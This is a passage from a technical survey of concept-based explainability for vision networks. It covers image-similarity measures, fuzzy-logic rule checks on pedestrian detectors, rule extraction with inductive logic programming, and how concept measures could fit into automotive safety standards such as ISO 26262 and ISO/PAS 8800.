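The cosine between two dictionary vectors compares concepts, such as stripes and dots. The same dictionary can also help to compare images, such as two striped shirts. Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues, in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?* (2026), represent each image by its feature strengths u and define the conceptual similarity of two images as

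CSIM = (u₁ · u₂) / (‖u₁‖ ‖u₂‖).

Suppose the features are stripes, flowers and long sleeves. A long-sleeved striped shirt has feature strengths (1, 0, 1) and a long-sleeved floral shirt has (0, 1, 1), so their CSIM is 0.5. A user who does not care about patterns can give the first two features a weight of zero, which raises the score to 1.

The researchers tested CSIM on pictures of clothes, using the network DINOv3 and an Archetypal SAE with 1,000 features. A slightly rotated picture scored 0.946 against the original, and a flipped one scored 0.995. A plain white image scored 0.069, while SSIM, an older measure that compares local image structure, gave it 0.731. The researchers chose the number of features to make CSIM do well on this kind of test, so the comparison with SSIM favours CSIM. They have not yet compared the scores with human judgements.

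CSIM treats every feature as unrelated to the others, so redundant features can distort it. If a dictionary has two stripe features whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, one striped shirt might activate only the first and another only the second. The CSIM between the two shirts would then be 0, although their reconstructed activations would have a cosine similarity of 0.95.

Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, avoid this by keeping the ordinary similarity f between the two activations and using the dictionary only to explain it. They remove one feature k from each image in turn and add up the two changes:

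eₖ = [f(a₁, a₂) − f(a₁ − u₁ₖvₖ, a₂)] + [f(a₁, a₂) − f(a₁, a₂ − u₂ₖvₖ)].

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations, vₖ is the feature's vector, and u₁ₖ and u₂ₖ are its strengths in the two images. Suppose one shirt has stripes of strength 2 and a collar of strength 1, the other has stripes and long sleeves of strength 1 each, and the three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The dot product of the activations is 2. Removing the stripes from either shirt reduces it to 0, so stripes have an importance of 4 and the other features have none. With cosine similarity, removing the collar raises the score from 0.63 to 0.71, so the collar's importance is negative, meaning it makes the shirts less alike.

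The evaluation of these explanations used a linear regression trained to predict the similarity of two images from the importance of 1,500 features. It accounted for 94% of the variation in cosine similarity, compared with 88% for a version based on CSIM and 74% for one based on gradients. A good result is partly to be expected, since the importances are calculated from changes in the same similarity score. For the dot product, the paper proves that the importances add up to exactly twice the score if the dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly. The test therefore shows that the explanation preserves the score, but not that people would name the features correctly.

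For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, stripes were the most important feature. The top five also included one that seems to respond to the contrast between the garment and its background. A shop could remove that feature from its search for similar clothes. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues caution that the method assumes concepts combine linearly and that it inherits any instability of the dictionary.

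### Errors of the second network

The measures in SemanticLens and the monosemanticity score all use a second network to determine what is similar, so that network's errors affect the result. Dreyer and colleagues compared three versions of CLIP by how well the labels each version assigned described the units. The table gives scores averaged over five networks and three data sets, where higher is better.

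| Second network | Concept name alone | "Photograph of a" plus the name |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP from OpenAI | 0.454 | 0.518 |
| CLIP from LAION | 0.435 | 0.491 |
| MobileCLIP | 0.497 | 0.542 |

Adding three words to the label changed the score about as much as switching to another version of CLIP. CLIP-Dissect, which chooses labels by how well they match a unit's activations on the example images, scored between 0.569 and 0.588 in all the settings tested, so it was more accurate than SemanticLens and less sensitive to these choices. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that CLIP-Dissect benefits from giving the example images different weights, and that SemanticLens could also weight them.

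A second network may also be insensitive to a property that matters. Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues found that a picture without its colours had a CSIM of 0.997 with the original, and one with inverted colours had 0.956. They attribute this to the vectors that DINOv3 produces. If DINOv2 is similarly insensitive to colour, a unit that responds to everything red would get a low monosemanticity score even though it detects a single, simple concept, because fire engines, strawberries and red dresses have little else in common.

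The opposite error can occur when both networks have learned the same accidental association. If the second network places oxen and palm trees close together because they often appear in the same photographs, a unit that responds to both will seem to have one clear meaning. Repeating the measurement with a second network trained on different images would help detect this error.

User studies can reveal such errors too, but the ones described here used everyday photographs, so they do not show how reliable the labels are for skin lesions. Dermatologists could test this by naming each unit's example images without seeing the phrase the second network chose.

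## Concept measures in a safety argument and in rule checking

Before putting a pedestrian detector in a car, a manufacturer has to show that the risk of it causing harm is acceptably low. For most electronics in cars, engineers follow ISO 26262, a standard on hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Among other things, it recommends dividing possible inputs into classes that the software should treat alike and testing values at the boundaries between them. This is straightforward if the input is a speed in km/h, but nobody can list the boundaries between all pictures with a pedestrian and all pictures without one. Schwalbe and Schels therefore consider the standard's methods insufficient for neural networks, which are complex, opaque and prone to systematic faults that those methods rarely detect.

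A manufacturer's safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Goal structuring notation is a common way to draw a safety case as a tree. Goals are claims, strategies describe how a claim divides into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence at the ends of the branches. For example, a test report might be the solution that supports the goal "the detector finds pedestrians in fog".

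### An argument tree for neural networks

The goal at the top of Schwalbe and Schels' tree is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. One branch covers the development process and another covers the network itself. The second branch includes the claim that systematic faults are unlikely, which rests on three further goals:

- The network performs safely on a representative test set (G5).
- It uses the correct concepts and relations (G6).
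- It is robust against small changes to its input (G7).

These goals address three ways a network can fail. It can generalise badly to new images, represent or combine information wrongly, or react to changes that should not matter. Schwalbe and Schels argue that images vary too much for tests alone to exclude all three, so a safety case also needs evidence that the network's internal structure makes sense.

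G6 divides into the claims that the network uses essential concepts (G8) and that it applies sensible reasoning to them (G9). Engineers can support G9 by showing that the network follows rules they already know (G10) or that rules extracted from the network are sensible (G11).

Schwalbe and Schels found that existing methods for examining a network's concepts, such as heat maps, were mostly qualitative, so they proposed concept analysis as a quantitative method. The table extends their tree by matching its claims with the measures from earlier sections.

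| Claim | Measure | What a good result supports | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential concepts are present (G8) | Embedding quality | A linear model can predict the concept from the layer | That the model detects the concept and not something that accompanies it |
| The network uses them (G8) | Influence on the output, such as the TCAV score | The output changes along the concept vector | That the concept itself causes the change |
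| The list of concepts is long enough (G8) | Completeness | The concepts suffice for most of the accuracy | That the original network decides by them |
| The reasoning is sensible (G9) | Similarity | Related concepts have similar vectors | That wrong similarities lead to more mistakes |
| The network follows known rules (G10) | Rule checks | The network seldom breaks the rule on the test images | That it makes no mistakes that leave the rule intact |
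| Extracted rules are sensible (G11) | Fidelity of learned rules | A readable rule gives the same answers | That the network reaches its answers in the same way |

G8 needs at least two measures, because a network can encode a concept without using it. In Schwalbe and Schels's example, a network needs to detect and distinguish digits to classify speed-limit signs. Their experiment supports the claim that the traffic-sign network encodes the digit 3. But it hardly tested whether the concept model could distinguish a 3 from a 5, and it did not measure influence, so the evidence for G8 is incomplete even in this simple case.

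The tree also does not specify which concepts are essential. Schwalbe and Schels define a sensible internal structure as one that experts judge to be beneficial or necessary for the task. Digits are an easy case, but it is less clear that a pedestrian detector needs a concept for "wrist". If the detector finds people reliably by their outlines, a low score for "wrist" may not matter.

### From choosing concepts to enforcing rules

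Schwalbe and Schels propose a workflow with five steps.

1. **Choose concepts and relations.** Candidates include those that software for generating artificial street scenes needs, and those that concept analysis has found in networks for similar tasks.
2. **Define a formal language** with these concepts and relations as its vocabulary.
3. **Write rules in this language.** Some express plausibility ("pedestrians usually don't fly"), while others express safety bounds ("pedestrian detection performance independent of clothing color").
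4. **Verify the rules** with solvers, which are programs that try to prove that a rule holds for every input in a given range.
5. **Enforce the rules if necessary**, for instance by retraining the network on examples that break them or by adding a penalty to its loss.

The fourth step is harder than it looks because a solver can prove a statement about the numbers that a concept model calculates, but not that those numbers correspond to heads or legs in the world. If the concept model for "head" also responds to footballs, a proof about "heads" covers footballs too. Many of the rules also contain "usually", so a single exception does not refute them, and a solver would need a more precise version.

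In a second workflow, the engineers split the network at a layer whose output people can interpret. They identify the concepts the network has learned, remove connections with low weights, look for a suitable place to divide the network, and retrain the parts if necessary. They can then assess each part separately. Schwalbe and Schels expect this to help because, according to earlier work they cite, the effort for a safety argument grows exponentially with the size of the network.

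When a network is split, information other than the named concepts can pass from one part to the next. Suppose the first part outputs 64 activation maps and engineers have found vectors for ten concepts in them. The second part receives all 64 maps and may use information that none of the ten vectors describes. To assess the second part separately, the engineers would have to account for that information too, or remove it with a bottleneck, which may reduce accuracy.

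The paper proposes both workflows but does not carry them out. Its experiment covers only the search for concept vectors. Schwalbe and her colleagues later tested two related ideas, checking known rules and extracting rules from a network, but they did not use solvers or enforce any rules.

### Checking a rule with fuzzy logic

The known rule was "Heads and limbs belong to a person". Schwalbe and colleagues write it as

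F(p) = IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p),

where p is a pixel. The first condition is true if a concept model finds an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle at p. The second is true if the detector has found a person close to p. In the main experiments, "close" meant at the same pixel, so the rule holds if the box around a detected person covers the body part. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which here means a body part without a detected person.

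Both networks output confidence values between 0 and 1 rather than true or false. A cut-off of 0.5 would treat 0.51 as 1 and 0.49 as 0. Fuzzy logic uses the values directly by replacing "or" and "implies" with arithmetic. Suppose the concept models give a pixel 0.6 for "arm", 0.5 for "wrist" and 0 for the other parts, and the detector gives it 0.3 for "person". The pixel's alarm value is then 1 minus the truth value of the rule.

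| Logic | Is it a body part? | Truth value of the rule | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean, cut-off 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 0.6 + 0.5) = 1 | min(1, 1 − 1 + 0.3) = 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gödel | max(0.6, 0.5) = 0.6 | max(1 − 0.6, 0.3) = 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 | 0.56 |

If the values for "arm" and "wrist" fell slightly, to 0.49 and 0.45, the Boolean alarm would drop from 1 to 0, but the product alarm would drop only from 0.56 to 0.50.

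Łukasiewicz and product logic treat two moderately confident concept models as stronger evidence than one. This is questionable for arms and wrists, because the "arm" mask includes the wrist, so the two models partly respond to the same thing. Gödel logic avoids double counting by using only the highest value.

The choice of implication matters more than the choice of logic. The table uses the strong implication, which defines "a implies b" as "not a, or b". In product logic, the residuated implication instead has the truth value b / a when b is smaller than a. Suppose a patch of sky has a value of 0.02 for body parts and 0.005 for a person. The residuated implication gives 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.25, so the alarm is 0.75 even though the patch almost certainly contains neither. The strong implication gives an alarm of 0.02. In the experiments, the residuated implication caused many false alarms,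 even after the researchers set concept values below 0.005 to zero.

Fuzzy logic also requires calibrated confidence values, so that about 80% of the pixels with a value of 0.8 for "leg" show a leg. Schwalbe and colleagues found that the largest gap between confidence and accuracy for concept models on Mask R-CNN averaged 0.62 when they trained with Dice loss and 0.15 with ordinary cross-entropy, so they used cross-entropy. A further calibration step, which estimates the uncertainty in the concept model's weights, brought only small improvements.

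### How many missed people the rule finds

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, using photographs from MS COCO that had not been used to train the detectors or the concept models. They smoothed the alarm values over windows of 33 × 33 pixels, about the height of a typical head in the test data, and used the highest result as the image's alarm value. They counted an image as faulty if the detector had missed at least half the pixels in one of these windows, according to the correct boxes around people.

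The table compares Boolean logic with calibrated Łukasiewicz logic. AUC is the probability that a faulty image has a higher alarm value than one without a fault, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| | Mask R-CNN, Boolean | Mask R-CNN, fuzzy | EfficientDet D1, Boolean | EfficientDet D1, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.671 | 0.695 |
| F1, alarm cut-off 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.295 | 0.421 | 0.592 |
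| F1, best alarm cut-off | 0.455 | 0.461 | 0.749 | 0.755 |

Fuzzy logic clearly helped at the default cut-off of 0.5, but choosing the best cut-off on the test images removed nearly all of its advantage. It is therefore most useful when there are no labelled images for choosing a cut-off.

The F1 scores look better than they are, because flagging every image would also score well. According to the paper, 27.7% of the test images were faulty. If this figure refers to Mask R-CNN, flagging every image would find all the faults with a precision of 0.277, giving an F1 score of 0.43, compared with 0.47 for the best rule check.

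The F10 scores also support this reading. F10 is a version of F1 that gives far more weight to finding every faulty image than to avoiding false alarms. All six variants tested on Mask R-CNN have a best F10 of 0.975, the same value that flagging every image gives when 27.7% are faulty. The six variants for EfficientDet D1 all have a best F10 of 0.993, which flagging every image would give if about 58% were faulty. If that is the share of faulty images, one of the paper's main results, a recall of at least 0.98 at a precision of at least 0.60, would be hardly better than flagging every image.

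With a stricter cut-off, the check on EfficientDet D1 reached a precision of at least 0.95, so almost every alarm was justified. It found at least a tenth of the faulty images but missed most of them. Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors. This holds if one accepts either many false alarms or many missed faults.

They also tested the reverse rule, "A person should have a body part", to find cases where the detector reported a person who wasn't there. These errors made up only 1.60% of the predicted boxes for Mask R-CNN and 0.03% for EfficientDet D1. The AUC was high for most variants (about 0.93 and 0.99), but the best F1 scores were only 0.25 and 0.12. F1 can be low despite a high AUC because the errors are so rare. For example, if 3 of 10,000 boxes are false, a check that finds all three and wrongly flags 1% of the rest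 raises about 100 false alarms.

The images that most clearly broke the first rule also showed patterns in the models' errors. Mask R-CNN tended to draw boxes that were too small around people when an object split their visible body into separate parts, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet D1 missed some people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Engineers can use such patterns to improve the models, for example by adding images of partly hidden people to the training data, even if the check is too unreliable to run in a car.

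### Learning rules from a network's concepts

One can also learn a rule that reproduces the network's answers and let people judge it, instead of checking a rule they already know. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020) did this in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* for networks that distinguish normal faces from scrambled ones. They used inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logical rules from examples. Such rules can express that the nose is above the mouth, whereas a heat map can only show that both matter.

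The researchers made the Picasso dataset by removing the eyes, nose and mouth from photographs of faces and pasting in features from other faces, either in the right places or mixed up. They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and the deeper ResNeXt-50 on 18,002 of these images. All three classified more than 99% of 1,998 test images correctly.

The method has four steps.

1. Train concept models for "eyes", "nose" and "mouth" on the network's layers.
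2. Reduce each predicted mask to a point, the centre of its largest connected area. For eyes, use the two largest areas.
3. Describe each image by facts such as "part A is a nose" and "part A is above part B". A part counts as above another if it is higher and its horizontal offset is at most about twice the vertical one.
4. Give these facts to Aleph, an ILP program, together with the network's answers. Aleph starts from a long list of conditions that describe one positive example, then looks for a shorter list that covers as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

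Aleph learned from 100 images, the 50 in each predicted class on which the network's confidence was closest to the boundary between the classes. Each resulting rule requires a nose and a mouth, plus the conditions in the table. Fidelity is the share of test images on which the rule and the network agree.

| Network | Further conditions for a face | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Another part is above the mouth, and both above and to the left of the nose | 99.05% |
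| VGG16 | The nose is above the mouth, and another part is above the nose | 99.60% |
| ResNeXt-50 | Same as VGG16 | 99.75% |

Rabold and colleagues conclude that the rules are faithful to the networks. They are faithful to the networks' answers, but this was almost bound to happen. Each network is right on more than 99% of the images, so any correct definition of a face in this dataset would agree with it on more than 99%, whatever happens inside the network. The rules disagree with the networks on only about 19, 8 and 5 of the 1,998 images. A better test would be whether a rule also reproduces the network's mistakes. (The 100 images used for learning came from the same 1,998, but leaving them out could change the fidelity only slightly.)

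The AlexNet rule shows how a rule can have high fidelity without being a sensible definition. It never compares the nose with the mouth, but it probably still rejects most faces in which the two have swapped places, because the nose is then too far below the eye for the eye to count as left of the nose. An expert judging whether this rule is sensible, as G11 requires, might well say no, even though the network's answers are almost all correct.

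The VGG16 rule requires only one part above the nose, so a face with one eye missing still counts as a face. One could test whether VGG16 agrees by covering an eye in an image. If its answer changed, the network would be using something that the rule omits. Rabold and colleagues did not run such a test, and they note that they did not check whether the three concepts were complete. They also describe the dataset as rather artificial and the experiment as a proof of concept.

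### Is the network or the concept model at fault?

A rule can be broken even when the detector has not missed a person. As with the poster and the football in the first section, the rule may have an exception or the concept model may have made a mistake. A real arm may also extend slightly beyond the person's box because the box is too small or because the concept model's low-resolution map makes the arm's mask too large.

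Labelled images can separate these cases. One could replace the concept model's output with the correct body-part masks and check the rule again. If the picture still breaks the rule, the detector's box misses a real body part, and if it now satisfies the rule, the concept model caused the alarm. MS COCO contains the labels for this test, but Schwalbe and colleagues do not report it. Their precision values show how often alarms coincide with missed people, but not how many of the other alarms come from bad concept models, exceptions or masks that extend too far.

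A bad concept model can also make a network look better than it is. If the model never detects a body part, the first half of the rule is always false, so the rule always holds and the network gets a perfect consistency score. Any requirement on rule consistency should therefore include a minimum score for the concept models.

The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Schwalbe and colleagues average the rule's truth value over all pixels and images to get a global consistency score. Mask R-CNN scored between 0.991 and 0.994 and EfficientDet D1 between 0.975 and 0.988, depending on the logic and calibration. They read this as evidence that Mask R-CNN is more consistent, but Mask R-CNN's concept models were also more accurate, so some of the difference may come from the concept models.

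The scores also seem high because most pixels show no body part, so the rule holds there automatically. If body parts cover 4% of the pixels and a quarter of those lie outside every detected person, the score is still 0.99. Averaging only over pixels where a concept model detects a body part would be more informative.

Another weakness is that the detector and the concept models are not independent, because both rely on the same early layers. If a person in dark clothes at night hardly changes the activations in those layers, the detector misses the person and the concept models probably miss the legs too, so there is no alarm. The check can only find people who are represented in some layer but missing from the final output. A second sensor, such as a laser scanner, would share fewer of the camera network's weaknesses.

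Even a correct alarm depends on what the rule's writers had in mind. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that rules about anatomy can lead to unfair safety guarantees. A check that relies on legs and ankles protects a wheelchair user with a blanket over their legs less well than someone who is walking, because fewer of the body parts in the rule are visible.

### From a score to a requirement

A measurement becomes evidence only if someone has decided which values are good enough. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British Standards Institution, Hawkins (2025) shows how to derive such a value for a stop sign detector. ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

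The derivation starts with a safety analysis of the vehicle, which determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The engineers then calculate the highest acceptable probability of missing any one sign, and how many camera frames the system must detect it in for the car to stop in time. The result is a requirement that the detector find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Two further requirements limit false detections and errors in position. Hawkins combines all three into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This step involves judgement, because one score can hide a bad trade-off between the three, and he says the engineers must justify it.

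No comparable derivation exists for concept measures. If a company required a set IoU of at least 0.3 for "leg", the same concept vector on Mask R-CNN would fail with the usual cut-off and pass with the best one, although the cut-off is not part of the detector. Similarly, if the company required a consistency score of at least 0.98, EfficientDet D1 would pass with product logic (0.982) but fail after calibration (0.977), even though calibration changes only the concept models.

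Justifying a threshold for a concept measure would require showing that networks below it miss more people. Mask R-CNN has better scores than the other detector for all five body parts and also covers people more accurately, which is consistent with such a link. But the two detectors also differ in size, architecture and image resolution, so the comparison cannot show that poor concepts cause missed people. Better evidence would come from training many versions of one detector and comparing their concept scores with their miss rates on partly hidden pedestrians. Until someone does this, thresholds rest on expert judgement, and they should be set by someone other than the developer of the network being assessed.

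### What a test set can establish

Rule checks need no labels once the concept models are ready, so engineers can run them on far more images than they could label. But a check can miss faulty images, so faults may be more common than alarms. If a check raises no alarm on 30,000 independent images, the true alarm rate is below about 3 / 30,000, or 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the check detects only one in ten faulty images, as it might at the strict cut-off for EfficientDet D1, the rate of faulty images could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

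This calculation assumes that the images are independent and resemble those the car will encounter. Thirty thousand consecutive frames from one drive are far from independent, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The calculation also assumes that the check finds the same share of faults on the road as on MS COCO. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like all methods based on testing, depends on representative data.

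Deliberately collecting difficult cases helps more than adding ordinary ones. In Hawkins' example, people who were not involved in development create the verification data and include extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A comparable set for concept models would show legs without a visible torso, people next to dogs, and hands without the objects they usually hold. It would test both the concept models and the detector, which is necessary because vectors trained without the intended concept can do almost as well on ordinary images.

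### What current standards ask for

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It adapts two older standards to systems that use artificial intelligence, taking its treatment of malfunctions from ISO 26262 and its treatment of functional insufficiencies from ISO 21448. A functional insufficiency means that a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation, as when a detector with no fault overlooks a half-hidden pedestrian. ISO 26262 alone does not cover such cases well.

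The specification gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project, along with guidance on deriving safety requirements, managing data, testing, and monitoring systems in operation. It has no general list of measurements that a network must pass. ISO explains that applications differ too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. The specification's stated scope does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

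The document's clause and annex headings do not mention concept analysis or explainability, but some of the clauses and annexes cover related problems. Clause 8 discusses the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. One annex deals with identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, which is also the aim of splitting a network into parts.

Concept measures could still contribute to an argument under this specification. In Hawkins' summary, verification must provide evidence that a system meets its safety requirements, and also "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A test set cannot easily provide that confidence if the unintended property also helps on the test images, as when a detector associates pedestrians with pavements. Measuring the influence of "pavement" on the detector's output might reveal this association. Hawkins'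 own example, however, relies on detection performance and robustness, not on concepts. A runtime rule check would fit better under the specification's measures during operation, provided that its false alarms did not make the car brake unnecessarily.

A second document deals with explainability directly but is not specific to cars. ISO/IEC published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* in September 2025 as a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254. The methods it describes include post hoc ones, which engineers apply to a finished network, and concept models belong to this category. It also has a section on how explainability can contribute to evaluating a system, but none of its headings mentions concept analysis either. A manufacturer that wants to use a concept score as evidence therefore has to provide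 its own justification for the method, the threshold and the test data.

The explainability document also has an annex on concerns and limitations, whose headings in a March 2025 draft include confirmation bias, over-interpretation and misinterpretation. Confirmation bias is a particular risk when people see the results before they judge whether a network's concepts are sensible, as they did in the similarity test for body parts.
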